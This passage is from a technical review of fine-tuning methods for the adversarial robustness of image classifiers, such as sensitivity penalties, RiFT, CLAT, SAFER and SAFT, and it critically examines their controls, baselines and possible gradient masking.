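| Fisher norm | Four networks | Not applicable | – |

The logit margin is the only measure with strong evidence for any of these uses, and that evidence is for flagging inputs within a model. No measure based on individual neurons has passed a within-group ranking test with dozens of models and a strong attack. Such a test would take fairly little compute for measures that need no attack, because RobustBench already lists AutoAttack results for 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues chose not to run their measure on the whole leaderboard because of the compute required, but testing even twenty or thirty of its models would have been more informative than testing four.

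To guide training, researchers have retrained networks on images that raise coverage and have penalised poor class separation. Neither method improved robustness against strong attacks. Researchers have tested neuron sensitivity and boundary distance more extensively in fine-tuning.

### Why a measure can fail once training optimises it

A measure can predict robustness across a set of models but stop predicting it once models are trained to improve the measure. Raw neuron sensitivity, for example, is roughly the size of a neuron's activations times their relative change under attack. If activation sizes in a set of models range from 0.9 to 1.1 while relative changes range from 0.1 to 0.6, nearly all the variation in sensitivity comes from the relative change. Sensitivity will then rank the models well by robustness if robustness depends on the relative change. Adding a penalty on sensitivity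 to the training loss can change this, because training can reduce the penalty by rescaling the layer, which is easier than reducing the relative change and does nothing for robustness.

The original correlation was real, but it depended on activation sizes staying about the same, which could no longer be assumed once training included the penalty. *RDI* suggests building the index into training to gain robustness without adversarial examples. Its evidence is a correlation among networks that were not trained to raise RDI, and the sine example showed that two networks can have the same RDI but completely different robustness.

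Conversely, a measure that predicts poorly can still be a good training target. AWP, which trains against worst-case changes to the weights, was the most robust defence in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. The corresponding measure is how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights. Across the 1,344 models, its τ was only −0.07 with the gap and 0.18 with test robust accuracy, so models whose loss rose more were, if anything, slightly more robust. Kim and colleagues also remark that flatness can help in training without being a reliable indicator.

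A ranking test therefore can't replace a training experiment, in which a control model starts from the same weights and gets the same adversarial fine-tuning without the measure. A second control helps show whether the measure itself caused a gain. For example, if the method penalises changes in the most sensitive neurons, this control would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen neurons.

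## Fine-tuning with a penalty on internal change

If a network's activations move too far under attack, an obvious remedy is to train them to move less. The usual recipe adds a penalty to the loss from adversarial training:

total loss = L_adv + λ · Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

L_adv is the classification loss on adversarial images. F(x) and F(x′) are a neuron's outputs on a clean image and on its adversarial version, and the sum runs over the neurons that the researcher has chosen. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to L_adv. When λ is zero, the method is plain adversarial training. When λ is very large, training can most easily lower the loss by making every neuron give the same output on every image, which reduces the penalty to zero but makes classification impossible. Researchers find a useful value between these extremes by trial and error.

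Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), one of the defences that Guo and colleagues compared, applies this method to the logits. Other defences apply the same method, or a similar one, to hidden layers.

### Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing

Zhang and colleagues built their version around neuron sensitivity, the average change in a neuron's output under attack. They call it Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, and it works as follows:

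1. Attack a standard model with PGD on its training images, and compute the sensitivity of every neuron.
2. In each of the upper layers, select the 10% of neurons with the highest sensitivity.
3. Freeze the lower layers, so that their weights stay as they were in the standard model.
4. Fine-tune the upper layers with the combined loss, penalising only the selected neurons.

In VGG-16, the upper layers were the last six convolutional layers, conv8 to conv13. Zhang and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and kept the one that gave the most robust model. Each of the six layers has 512 neurons in the usual design, so the penalty covers about 300 of the 3,072 neurons. The weight λ was 5, so if an image had only two selected neurons, with average changes of 0.35 and 0.15, the penalty would be 0.5 and would add 2.5 to the loss.

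They compared this method with adversarial training, with ALP and with three variants of their own. PGD took ten steps at a budget of 8/255, and NAttack uses no gradients. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Clean images | PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| ALP | 84.4 | 36.5 | 43.1 |
| Penalty on all neurons | 85.2 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
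| Penalty on a random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalty on the sensitive 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Sensitive 10%, reselected each epoch | 85.8 | 39.4 | 44.0 |

Penalising the sensitive neurons gave 2.2 points more accuracy under PGD than adversarial training did, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. With a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. The ImageNet experiment did not test penalising all neurons or random ones.

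The variants share the same layers, loss and λ, but penalize different neurons. The choice of neurons clearly makes some difference, because the sensitive neurons gave better results than the random ones under all six attacks in the paper. But the strength of the penalty also differs between variants, because it is a sum over neurons and not an average. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which the ten most sensitive change by 0.5 each and the other 90 by 0.1 each. The penalty is 5 for the sensitive neurons, 14 for all neurons and about 1.4 for ten random neurons. With the same λ for all three, the penalty on all neurons may have been too strong and the penalty on random neurons too weak. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each variant.

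The experiment also lacks a model with the same frozen layers and fine-tuning but no penalty, so we can't tell how much of the 2.2 points comes from the penalty. The penalty's effect could even be larger than 2.2 points. Freezing the lower layers may reduce robustness, as the low PGD score for random neurons might suggest, and the penalty on sensitive neurons would then have made up for that loss as well. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that penalising random neurons is harmful, but the random variant did slightly better than adversarial training under four of the other five attacks, including NAttack.

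Zhang and colleagues did not test the method with AutoAttack. NAttack, which does not use gradients, did no better than PGD, and this is some evidence against severe gradient masking. But a gain of 2.2 points is small enough that it could disappear under a stronger attack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Guo and colleagues, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the defended models' accuracy by between 0.6 and 5.2 points.

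Two details make the result surprising enough to need replication. First, the printed algorithm generates the adversarial images once, before fine-tuning, and does not regenerate them as the model changes. Fixed adversarial images usually give little protection against new attacks, so the researchers may have regenerated them without listing the step. Second, the network did better than one with full adversarial training, even though its first seven layers were frozen and came from a standard model. Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining the late layers of a standard network on adversarial examples did not make it robust.

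### Activation alignment and its adaptive attack

Kuang and colleagues describe their method, Fine-Grained Activation Alignment (FGAA), as a way to raise the overlap between the neurons active on clean and adversarial images. They replace convolutions in the network's last block with modules that reweight the features. Each module contains a small classifier that predicts the class from the features it receives, and the module multiplies every feature by that classifier's weight for one class. It uses the true class during training and the predicted class during testing. The training loss adds the small classifiers' errors on adversarial images to the network's own, but has no explicit penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial activations.

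FGAA raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.20% to 62.68% when combined with ordinary adversarial training. These figures are hard to trust. The 56.20% baseline is about 12 points higher than the 44.28% and 43.68% that two other groups report for ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture. Accuracy was also lower under 20-step PGD (45.50%) than under AutoAttack, even though PGD is the weaker attack, as in Kuang and colleagues' TRADES results.

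There are several signs that FGAA masks gradients:

- Under an attack based on CW, the FGAA model's accuracy was 86.62%, higher than its 86.19% on clean images.
- When PGD used only the loss at the network's final layer, accuracy rose to 92.34%, so the attack was correcting errors instead of causing them.
- At a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, the model still classified 36.43% of images correctly under PGD. A comparable model with a different activation module scored 2.48%.

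Kuang and colleagues also designed attacks on their own defence. One of these, the strongest attack in the paper, uses a 100-step version of PGD to target the first FGAA module directly. It reduced accuracy to 38.48%, while plain adversarial training kept 42.75% under a 100-step attack, so by this measure the module made the network less robust. In VGG-16, the module lowered accuracy at the end of training even under ordinary PGD, from 46.70% to 42.54%.

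Related modules have the same problem in a milder form. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, retested several of them on a ResNet-18 with a common training setup. CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, suppress whole channels that respond too strongly to adversarial images. The researchers' own module, A3, multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1. During training they also run an amplified version, with factors between 1 and 2, and penalise the network if the reduced version has the higher loss. Another term in the loss brings the logits for clean and adversarial images closer together. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent:

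| Module added to adversarial training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

CAS and CIFS improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack. A3 improved accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Results from PGD alone would have made all three methods look successful and overstated the gain from A3.

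### The feature gap during fine-tuning

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025). They fine-tuned standard models on adversarial examples for 20 epochs, measuring the feature gap as they went. The feature gap is the ℓ∞ distance between the feature vectors of a clean image and its adversarial version. It tended to grow in all three existing methods they examined, although they had expected it to shrink.

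They explain this by dividing an adversarial image's features into an intrinsic part, which helps to identify the true class, and a confused part, which comes from the perturbation. Their method tries to separate the two during fine-tuning:

1. Pass the adversarial image's feature vector through two linear layers, which produce the vectors f₁ and f₂.
2. Train the second linear layer so that the classifier assigns f₂ to the most likely wrong class. This makes f₂ a model of the confused part.
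3. Train the rest of the network to classify f₁ correctly, and to make f₁ point in a different direction from f₂.
4. Also pull f₁ towards the feature vector that the original standard model gives for the clean image.

After training, the researchers discard the second linear layer and merge the first into the network's last layer, so the finished model has the same architecture as before. It has no random or discontinuous step that might mask gradients from an attacker.

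Steps 3 and 4 use the angular distance between feature vectors, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Shrinking the vectors doesn't change the angle, so the network can't reduce this kind of penalty that way.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.48% with plain adversarial fine-tuning and 47.40% with the full method. It was 46.81% with step 4 alone and 46.88% with the two linear layers but no alignment. For a larger WideResNet, accuracy was 48.49% with plain fine-tuning and 51.62% with the full method. The plain model starts from the same weights and also fine-tunes for 20 epochs, so it provides the kind of control that was missing for Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing.

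Other methods are more robust on some networks. Training a ResNet-18 with TRADES gave 48.52% but took 6,360 seconds, compared with 1,510 for standard training and fine-tuning together. On the WideResNet, disentanglement also did better than TRADES, which scored 49.22%.

The gains are real but modest, and it is less clear that a smaller feature gap causes them. The table includes ARREST, an earlier fine-tuning method that also constrains the network's features.

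| Fine-tuning method | Feature gap | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 0.236 | 83.93 | 45.48 |
| ARREST | 0.453 | 85.71 | 46.23 |
| Disentanglement | 0.212 | 84.88 | 47.40 |

ARREST has almost twice the feature gap of plain fine-tuning, yet it is slightly more robust. Zhou and colleagues also report that the fine-tuning methods always performed best in the last epoch, so the gap in the existing methods was growing while the models approached their best performance. The gap is a raw distance, so it may have grown because the features themselves became larger. Dividing it by the size of the clean feature vector would show whether the relative change had grown too.

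### Resampling feature statistics

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate the internal change an attack causes, instead of penalizing it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do this with a version of their noise module, which resamples the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, and train the network on the result. For each channel, the program checks whether the attack raised or lowered the mean, then adds random noise in the same direction. It does the same for the standard deviation. If the mean fell from 0.8 on the clean image to 0.7 under attack, for example, the resampled mean might be 0.64. The researchers compare this to fine-tuning with a stronger attack.

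Fine-tuning an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for 20 epochs improved its accuracy under 20-step PGD with all 15 combinations of noise levels tested, from 51.53% to as much as 53.02%. Under AutoAttack, the original model's accuracy was 46.82%. Eight of the fine-tuned models did better, reaching up to 47.10%, and seven did worse, falling as low as 45.41%. The model with the highest PGD accuracy lost 0.84 percentage points under AutoAttack compared with the original.

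Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the AutoAttack gain very limited. There may be no real gain, because the largest in 15 attempts was only 0.28 points, which could easily come from chance. They also don't report a comparison model trained for 20 more epochs without the noise. The much larger gains elsewhere in their paper, such as a rise from 0.5% to 83.7% under CW, come from adding random noise at test time, which can mask gradients.

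### Confining sensitivity to the region near the boundary

A classifier has to respond to small changes near its decision boundary, where its answer switches, but strong responses elsewhere don't help it switch. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore proposes controlling where a network is sensitive as well as how sensitive it is.

The hidden expansion is the largest factor by which the hidden layers stretch a tiny change to an input. Both this expansion and the part of it that affects the final layer's output are computed for each input. With two classes, the final layer computes the score from the hidden features along a single direction, so movement at right angles to that direction does not change the score.

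One of the paper's examples has two hidden features, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and a final layer that uses only the first. At the boundary, x₁ = 0, the hidden expansion is 1.01 and the detectable part is 1. At x₁ = 1, the hidden expansion doubles to 2.04, but the detectable part falls to 0.42. Someone who measured only hidden change would conclude that the network is most fragile near x₁ = 1, where its score is relatively stable.

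The fine-tuning loss has three extra terms. One penalises the network if its detectable expansion doesn't fall with distance from the boundary. Another penalises expansion that the final layer can't detect. The last keeps the network's scores close to those it had before fine-tuning, which also keeps the boundary in roughly the same place.

Panahi and colleagues ran the test on the two-moons dataset, in which each input is a point in a plane and the classes form two interlocking half-circles. They trained a network with only four neurons per layer for 500 epochs, then trained two copies of it for 1,000 more, one with the ordinary loss and the other with the new terms added. Of 4,813 test points, 924 had a larger hidden expansion than the nearest boundary point did in the first copy, compared with six in the second. The median robustness estimate was 0.95 in the first copy and 2.18 in the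 second, and their accuracies were 96.94% and 96.96%.

That estimate is the size of the score divided by the norm of its gradient, which is the distance DeepFool moves the input in its first step. It equals the distance to the boundary only if the score is linear. In one dimension, the scores 2x and tanh(2x) both have their boundary at zero, so the input x = 1 is at a distance of 1 in both cases. The estimate is 1 for the first score but about 6.8 for the second, because tanh is nearly flat at that point. Making a network less sensitive away from its boundary can raise the estimate in the same way, without moving the boundary.

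The reported median distance to the decision boundary, 2.18, is probably too large. In the usual version of the dataset, before any noise is added, every point is within about 1.1 units of the other class. A straight line between two correctly classified points of opposite classes must cross the boundary, so the true distances can't be much larger than 1.1 unless the researchers used a different scale. They ran no attack, although with only two inputs they could have measured the distances almost exactly on a fine grid. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can rearrange hidden sensitivity in a tiny network, but not that this makes the network more robust.

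### Cause or consequence

Small internal change guarantees robustness if no perturbation within the budget can move the last layer's features far enough to close the logit gap.

A penalty doesn't enforce this condition, because it only reduces the average change for the perturbations that PGD finds and doesn't preserve the logit gap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the features must move by at least 5 to close a gap of 3, and that an attack moves them by 8. If fine-tuning halves the movement to 4 but also halves the gap to 1.5, the minimum movement needed to close the gap falls to 2.5. The attack still moves the features 1.6 times as far as the minimum.

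The experiments don't show that reducing internal change causes the improvement in robustness. Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing reduced sensitivity in the fine-tuned layers to below the level in the adversarially trained model, but improved accuracy under PGD by only 2.2 points. In the disentanglement experiments, aligning adversarial features with clean ones improved AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points. Increasing the weight on alignment then raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, each by less than 0.6 points. If smaller internal change caused the gain, more alignment should have helped, at least up to a point. Perhaps the network benefits because the standard model's features are good examples of how to represent each class, in which case the smaller gap between adversarial and clean features would be a side effect.

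Adversarial training also lowers relative sensitivity without any penalty, which fits the same explanation.

### Meeting the penalty without becoming robust

Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing penalises raw differences, so a network can reduce the penalty by rescaling a layer. Zhang and colleagues also report the drop in sensitivity in raw units, so some of it could come from smaller activations. Penalising the sensitivity ratio or an angle instead would prevent this problem.

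Fine-tuning can also shift the disturbance to neurons that the penalty doesn't cover. With only 10% of neurons penalized, the other 90% could carry a larger change to the logits. This was probably not a serious problem for Zhang and colleagues, because reselecting the sensitive neurons each epoch would have caught such a shift, and doing so gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the same neurons throughout.

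Gradient masking is harder to detect. A failed attack barely changes the activations, so training can lower the penalty by making PGD fail. An evaluator who then uses only PGD would mistake PGD's failure for robustness.

PGD can overstate the robustness of a network trained with such a penalty, as an early penalty on single neurons shows. In 2020, Suri and Evans trained a VGG-19 without adversarial examples, using the revised version of their penalty, which limited how much any one feature could contribute to the logits. The network's clean accuracy was 92.9%, and PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts fooled it on 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than the 50.7% for an adversarially trained network. But their narrower attack, which targets 16 single features in turn, fooled it on 66.9%. The same attack fooled the adversarially trained network on 47.9%, fewer than PGD did. PGD had evidently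 missed many adversarial examples for the network with the penalty, whose true robust accuracy was at most about a third.

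## Choosing which layers to fine-tune

Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing freezes layers chosen by trial and error. Other methods score every layer and use the scores to choose which layers to train.

An engineer can use such a score in two opposite ways. An adversarially trained model usually has lower clean accuracy than a standard one, so the engineer may want to fine-tune it on clean images without losing robustness. In that case, the engineer would change only the layers that matter least for robustness. To make a model more robust, the engineer would instead train only the weakest layers on adversarial examples.

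Any improvement may have causes other than the score used to choose the layers. Long adversarial training tends to overfit, so robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. Freezing most of the network may limit this overfitting, whichever layers stay trainable. The training schedule may also help. The natural control is to fine-tune the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same schedule.

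### Robust Critical Fine-Tuning

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for the layer that matters least. They score a layer by how much damage a small change to its weights can do:

criticality(i) = max R(θ + Δ) − R(θ), where Δ changes only layer i and ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ 0.1 · ‖θᵢ‖₂

Here θ is all the weights, θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and R is the average loss on attacked images. The limit on Δ is a tenth of the layer's size, so rescaling a layer doesn't change this score, though it does change neuron sensitivity.

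The method, RiFT for short, has four steps:

1. Attack the adversarially trained model with ten-step PGD, and keep the resulting images.
2. For each layer in turn, change its weights within the limit so as to raise the loss on those images. The rise in loss is the layer's score.
3. Fine-tune only the lowest-scoring layer, on clean images, for ten epochs.
4. Mix the old and new weights as (1 − α)·θ_old + α·θ_new. Keep the α with the highest clean accuracy among those that lower robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

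With α = 0.7, for example, a weight that rose from 0.50 to 0.60 during fine-tuning ends up at 0.57. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

By definition, no change within the limit can raise the robust loss by more than the layer's score. But step 2 underestimates the true maximum, because a real attacker would adapt the images to the changed weights. Step 3 also doesn't keep the weights within the limit. In practice, preserving robustness depends on the mixing in step 4.

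The scores vary enormously. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to the least critical layer raised the loss by 0.09 and cost 2.9 points of robust accuracy. The worst change to the most critical layer raised the loss by 12.94 and cost 53.0 points, nearly all the robust accuracy the model had. These are the results of fine-tuning different parts of that network, in per cent:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean images | Corrupted images | PGD |
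|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 73.56 | 53.63 |
| All | 83.56 | 75.48 | 52.66 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 75.16 | 52.75 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 75.42 | 52.48 |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 75.69 | 53.65 |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41 | 75.61 | 52.47 |

Clean accuracy rises by about two points whichever layers are fine-tuned, so using the score to choose layers doesn't add to that gain. At most, it avoids losing the one point of robust accuracy that the other choices lose.

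Even that point is uncertain. Step 4 can always return the original model (α = 0), so no properly mixed model should lose more than 0.1 points. All the alternatives in the table lose about a point or more, so it seems only the model with the least critical layer fine-tuned went through step 4. Zhu and colleagues' plots of accuracy along the whole path from old to new weights are better evidence. In these plots, clean accuracy rose without a loss of robustness only when the least critical layer was fine-tuned. But the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen layer, and training the two least critical layers reduced robustness as much as training the most critical one.

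The score also measures a worst case that fine-tuning doesn't come close to. Changing the most critical layer's weights could lower robust accuracy by 53 points, but training that layer on clean images lowered it by only 1.2, presumably because ordinary training rarely moves the weights in the most harmful direction.

### CLAT

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, look for the weakest layers instead. Their score disturbs the image and measures the hidden features, whereas RiFT's disturbs the weights. With Fᵢ(x) for the output of layer i and Nᵢ for the number of entries in it, the weakness of the features at that layer is

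W(i) = (1/Nᵢ) · average over x of max ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂

where the maximum is over perturbations δ within the budget. The criticality index is the factor by which the layer increases the weakness:

C(i) = W(i) / W(i − 1)

If the weakness after three successive layers is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12, the second layer has an index of 1.5 and the third an index of 4, so the third is the one to repair. The index of a network's first layer is W(1), which isn't a ratio, so it can't be compared with the others. Finding the worst δ separately for each layer would be slow, so Gopal and colleagues run one PGD attack on the network's final output and use the resulting images for every layer. With ten images, they find nearly the same critical layers as with a hundred.

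The index is similar to the amplification ratio that Yun and colleagues used to detect attacks, and rescaling a layer changes both in the same way.

The index also depends on the number of entries, N. If every entry changes by a, the ℓ2 norm is a√N, and dividing by N gives a/√N. A layer that halves the number of entries, as happens at the start of each stage after the first in a ResNet-18, therefore has an index of about 1.41 even when the change per entry stays the same.

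CLAT starts from a partly trained model, usually after 50 epochs of adversarial training. It then trains only the 5% or so of layers with the highest criticality indices for another 50 epochs, reselecting them every ten epochs. The loss is the classification loss on clean images plus a penalty, which is a weight λ times the change in the selected layers' features under attack.

CLAT trains between 0.6% of the parameters (one layer of a VGG-19) and 5.2% (one layer of a ResNet-18) at a time. It trains more over the whole run because the selected layers change. In a ResNet-50, it selected three layers at each of epochs 70, 80 and 90, for a total of seven different layers.

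On CIFAR-10, CLAT improved on plain adversarial training by 1.7 to 3.2 points under ten-step PGD and by 1.3 to 3.3 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose too, by 2.4 points for both ResNets. Gopal and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the layers, with these accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Layers trained in the second phase | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
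| All (plain adversarial training) | 40.48 | 46.22 | 47.56 |
| Random | 33.50 | 40.29 | 39.81 |
| Lowest index | 40.91 | 47.10 | 48.81 |
| Highest index (CLAT) | 42.86 | 49.45 | 49.91 |
| Highest index, never chosen again | – | 46.08 | 47.12 |

CLAT beats training random layers by more than nine points, but training the layers with the lowest index also beats training random ones, by seven to nine points, so CLAT's lead is not strong evidence for the index. If the index showed which layers need repair, training the layers that need it least should do no better than training random ones. Something else must have lowered the random version's score. Gopal and colleagues tuned the number of layers for the highest-index and lowest-index versions, but may not have done so for the random one.

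The highest-index and lowest-index versions differ by 1.1 to 2.4 points, which is a safer estimate of what the score contributes. The lowest-index version still beats plain adversarial training by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and that gain can't be due to picking weak layers.

Choosing the layers again every ten epochs seems to matter about as much as choosing them by the index. A model that fine-tuned the same high-index layers throughout did worse than one that regularly switched between low-index layers, and slightly worse than plain adversarial training. Perhaps the main benefit comes from training different small parts of the network in turn.

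The comparison with plain adversarial training also has problems. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the baseline's clean and PGD accuracies match those of Zhu and colleagues to two decimals, so Gopal and colleagues appear to have taken them from that paper. Zhu and colleagues attacked with a budget of 8/255, but Gopal and colleagues evaluated CLAT with 0.03, or 7.65/255. The baseline loses about 3.5 points for each additional 1/255 of budget, so the smaller budget alone could account for 1.2 points of CLAT's 1.7-point gain under PGD. Under AutoAttack, CLAT's accuracy of 42.86% is below the roughly 44% that other groups report for plain adversarial training of the same architecture.

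RiFT and CLAT also identify different layers as critical. In the ResNet-18, RiFT's most critical layer is in the last block, whereas CLAT's top five are all among the first twelve layers. The results can differ because a layer can be easy to damage (RiFT's meaning of "critical") without enlarging the disturbance that passes through it (CLAT's meaning).

### SAFER

In 2025, most of the same researchers turned to vision transformers. Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER*, argue that CLAT's index works poorly there because a transformer mixes several types of layer whose outputs aren't comparable. They score a layer by its sharpness, the most that the adversarial loss can rise when the layer's weights move by a small fixed distance. For a tiny movement, this is proportional to the size of the gradient:

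sharpness(i) ∝ ‖∂L_adv / ∂wᵢ‖₂

so one backward pass scores every layer. A sharp layer is supposed to be one that has overfitted, because its low loss depends on having exactly the right weights.

SAFER's score is almost the same quantity as RiFT's, but it is used in the opposite way. RiFT avoids the layers where changing the weights could do the most harm, because it trains on clean images and could reduce robustness. SAFER trains those layers on adversarial images to make them less sensitive to such changes. But SAFER lets every layer's weights move the same distance, whatever their size, so its score depends on their scale. Multiplying the gradient norm by the norm of the layer's weights would correct this.

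SAFER trains about 5% of the layers, the sharpest ones, and reselects them every ten epochs. It trains them with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights that still give a low loss when they are changed slightly.

The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 for three transformers. DeiT-Ti is very small, and Swin-B is large and compares patches within local windows.

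| Network | Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | All layers, without SAM | 75.46 | 48.10 | 43.62 |
| | All layers, with SAM | 77.12 | 54.45 | 45.12 |
| | Random layers, with SAM | 79.15 | 65.46 | 45.38 |
| | Sharpest layers, with SAM | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | All layers, without SAM | 79.59 | 50.86 | 46.37 |
| | All layers, with SAM | 80.11 | 52.10 | 48.11 |
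| | Random layers, with SAM | 80.19 | 64.35 | 46.19 |
| | Sharpest layers, with SAM | 83.40 | 68.89 | 50.12 |
| Swin-B | All layers, without SAM | 83.36 | 50.19 | 46.89 |
| | Random layers, with SAM | 81.73 | 49.72 | 44.38 |
| | Sharpest layers, with SAM | 86.78 | 53.65 | 52.00 |

Most of the improvement under PGD from training a few layers is not real robustness. For DeiT-Ti, SAFER gains 20.4 points under PGD over training without SAM, and training random layers gains 17.4. Under AutoAttack, SAFER gains 6.5 points and random layers gain 1.8. ViT-S shows the same pattern. For both networks, accuracy is 18 to 20 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack when only a few layers are trained, compared with 4.5 points higher when all layers are trained without SAM.

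Gopal and colleagues rule out gradient masking because attacks built against other networks succeed less often than direct attacks. That check would catch severe masking but can miss moderate masking, and the gap to AutoAttack suggests some is present.

Under AutoAttack, fine-tuning the sharpest layers beat fine-tuning random ones by 4.7, 3.9 and 7.6 points. This is the best evidence that choosing layers by any of the three scores improves robustness, since fine-tuning random layers did about as well as fine-tuning all layers for DeiT-Ti and only two points worse for ViT-S. But the result comes from one group and three networks, so another group should repeat it.

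*SAFER* also reports that RiFT and CLAT reduce the robustness of transformers. DeiT-Ti's accuracy under PGD fell from 48.10% to 44.32% with RiFT and to 46.29% with CLAT. The RiFT result is odd, because the mixing step should have prevented a loss of that size. The same comparison casts doubt on CLAT's gain on a convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, where plain adversarial training reached 57.40% and CLAT reached 57.11%. The CLAT paper reports a lower baseline of 55.40%, so whether CLAT improves that network depends on which baseline is right.

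### Choosing individual weights

The gradient can also score individual weights. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) runs one epoch of adversarial training on a standard model and averages the absolute gradient of each weight. Its method, SAFT, then trains only the top 5% of the weights in the main matrices. In the vision transformer ViT-B, 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total gradient.

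They compared several ways of choosing the same number of weights in that network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Weights trained | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest 5% | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Top 5% by gradient on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Top 5% by gradient on adversarial images (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |
| All | 85.04 | 43.60 |

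The choice of weights clearly matters in this experiment, but less than the table suggests. All the versions used the same learning rate, and each training step moves a weight roughly in proportion to its gradient. The weights with the largest adversarial gradients therefore also move furthest in a given number of steps. The alternatives have at most 54% clean accuracy, although they started from a model with 96%, so they may not have finished learning. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each version.

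A better comparison is with methods that train few parameters and use no score. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each large matrix. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, reached 40.29% under AutoAttack on the same network, compared with 41.61% for SAFT and 41.16% for training all the parameters. By this comparison, using the score adds about 1.3 points, or somewhat more given that SAFT trained a third fewer parameters than DoRA.

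SAFT didn't generally beat full training. Under AutoAttack it was two points behind on ViT-S and nearly three behind on Swin-B. It reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes but took as long per step, since the program still computes every gradient. Selecting weights by gradient therefore saves memory with a small loss of robustness, and sometimes none.

Unlike CLAT, SAFT worked without updating its selection during training, even though only 56% of the selected weights would still have been in the top 5% by epoch 10. SAFT may not have needed to update its selection because its weights are spread through the whole network, whereas CLAT's fixed selection limited training to a few layers.

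### Fine-tuning fewer parameters without a score

Freezing most of a network does not seem to be enough by itself to improve robustness. *Elytra* (2025) reports that in ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of a vision transformer, without a score to choose the frozen parameters, freezing fewer parameters gave better accuracy under attack. In the CLAT and SAFER experiments, training randomly chosen layers mostly did no better under AutoAttack than training the whole network.

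Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven ways of fine-tuning a standard vision transformer on clean images. They used six datasets, five of them for adversarial attacks. They measured clean and robust accuracy many times during training, kept the points that no other point beat on both, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better set of available compromises. The table shows four of the seven methods:

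| Parameters trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the biases (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Small added modules (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Only the last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and that methods that modify the attention layers, such as Compacter, suit complex ones. But BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three complex datasets, so it is a good choice on all five datasets. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the results. Training only the last layer and training everything both did poorly on most datasets, while BitFit, which trains very few parameters, did well. The location of the trained parameters seems to matter, but an engineer can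 learn that by comparing a few standard methods, without scoring any layer.

The stopping time had a larger effect than most choices of layer. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. These figures are for a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and the models had no adversarial training, so they show how fine-tuning reduces the little robustness a model has without being trained for it. They don't show which layers to train for robustness at 8/255.

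### Raising the budget gradually

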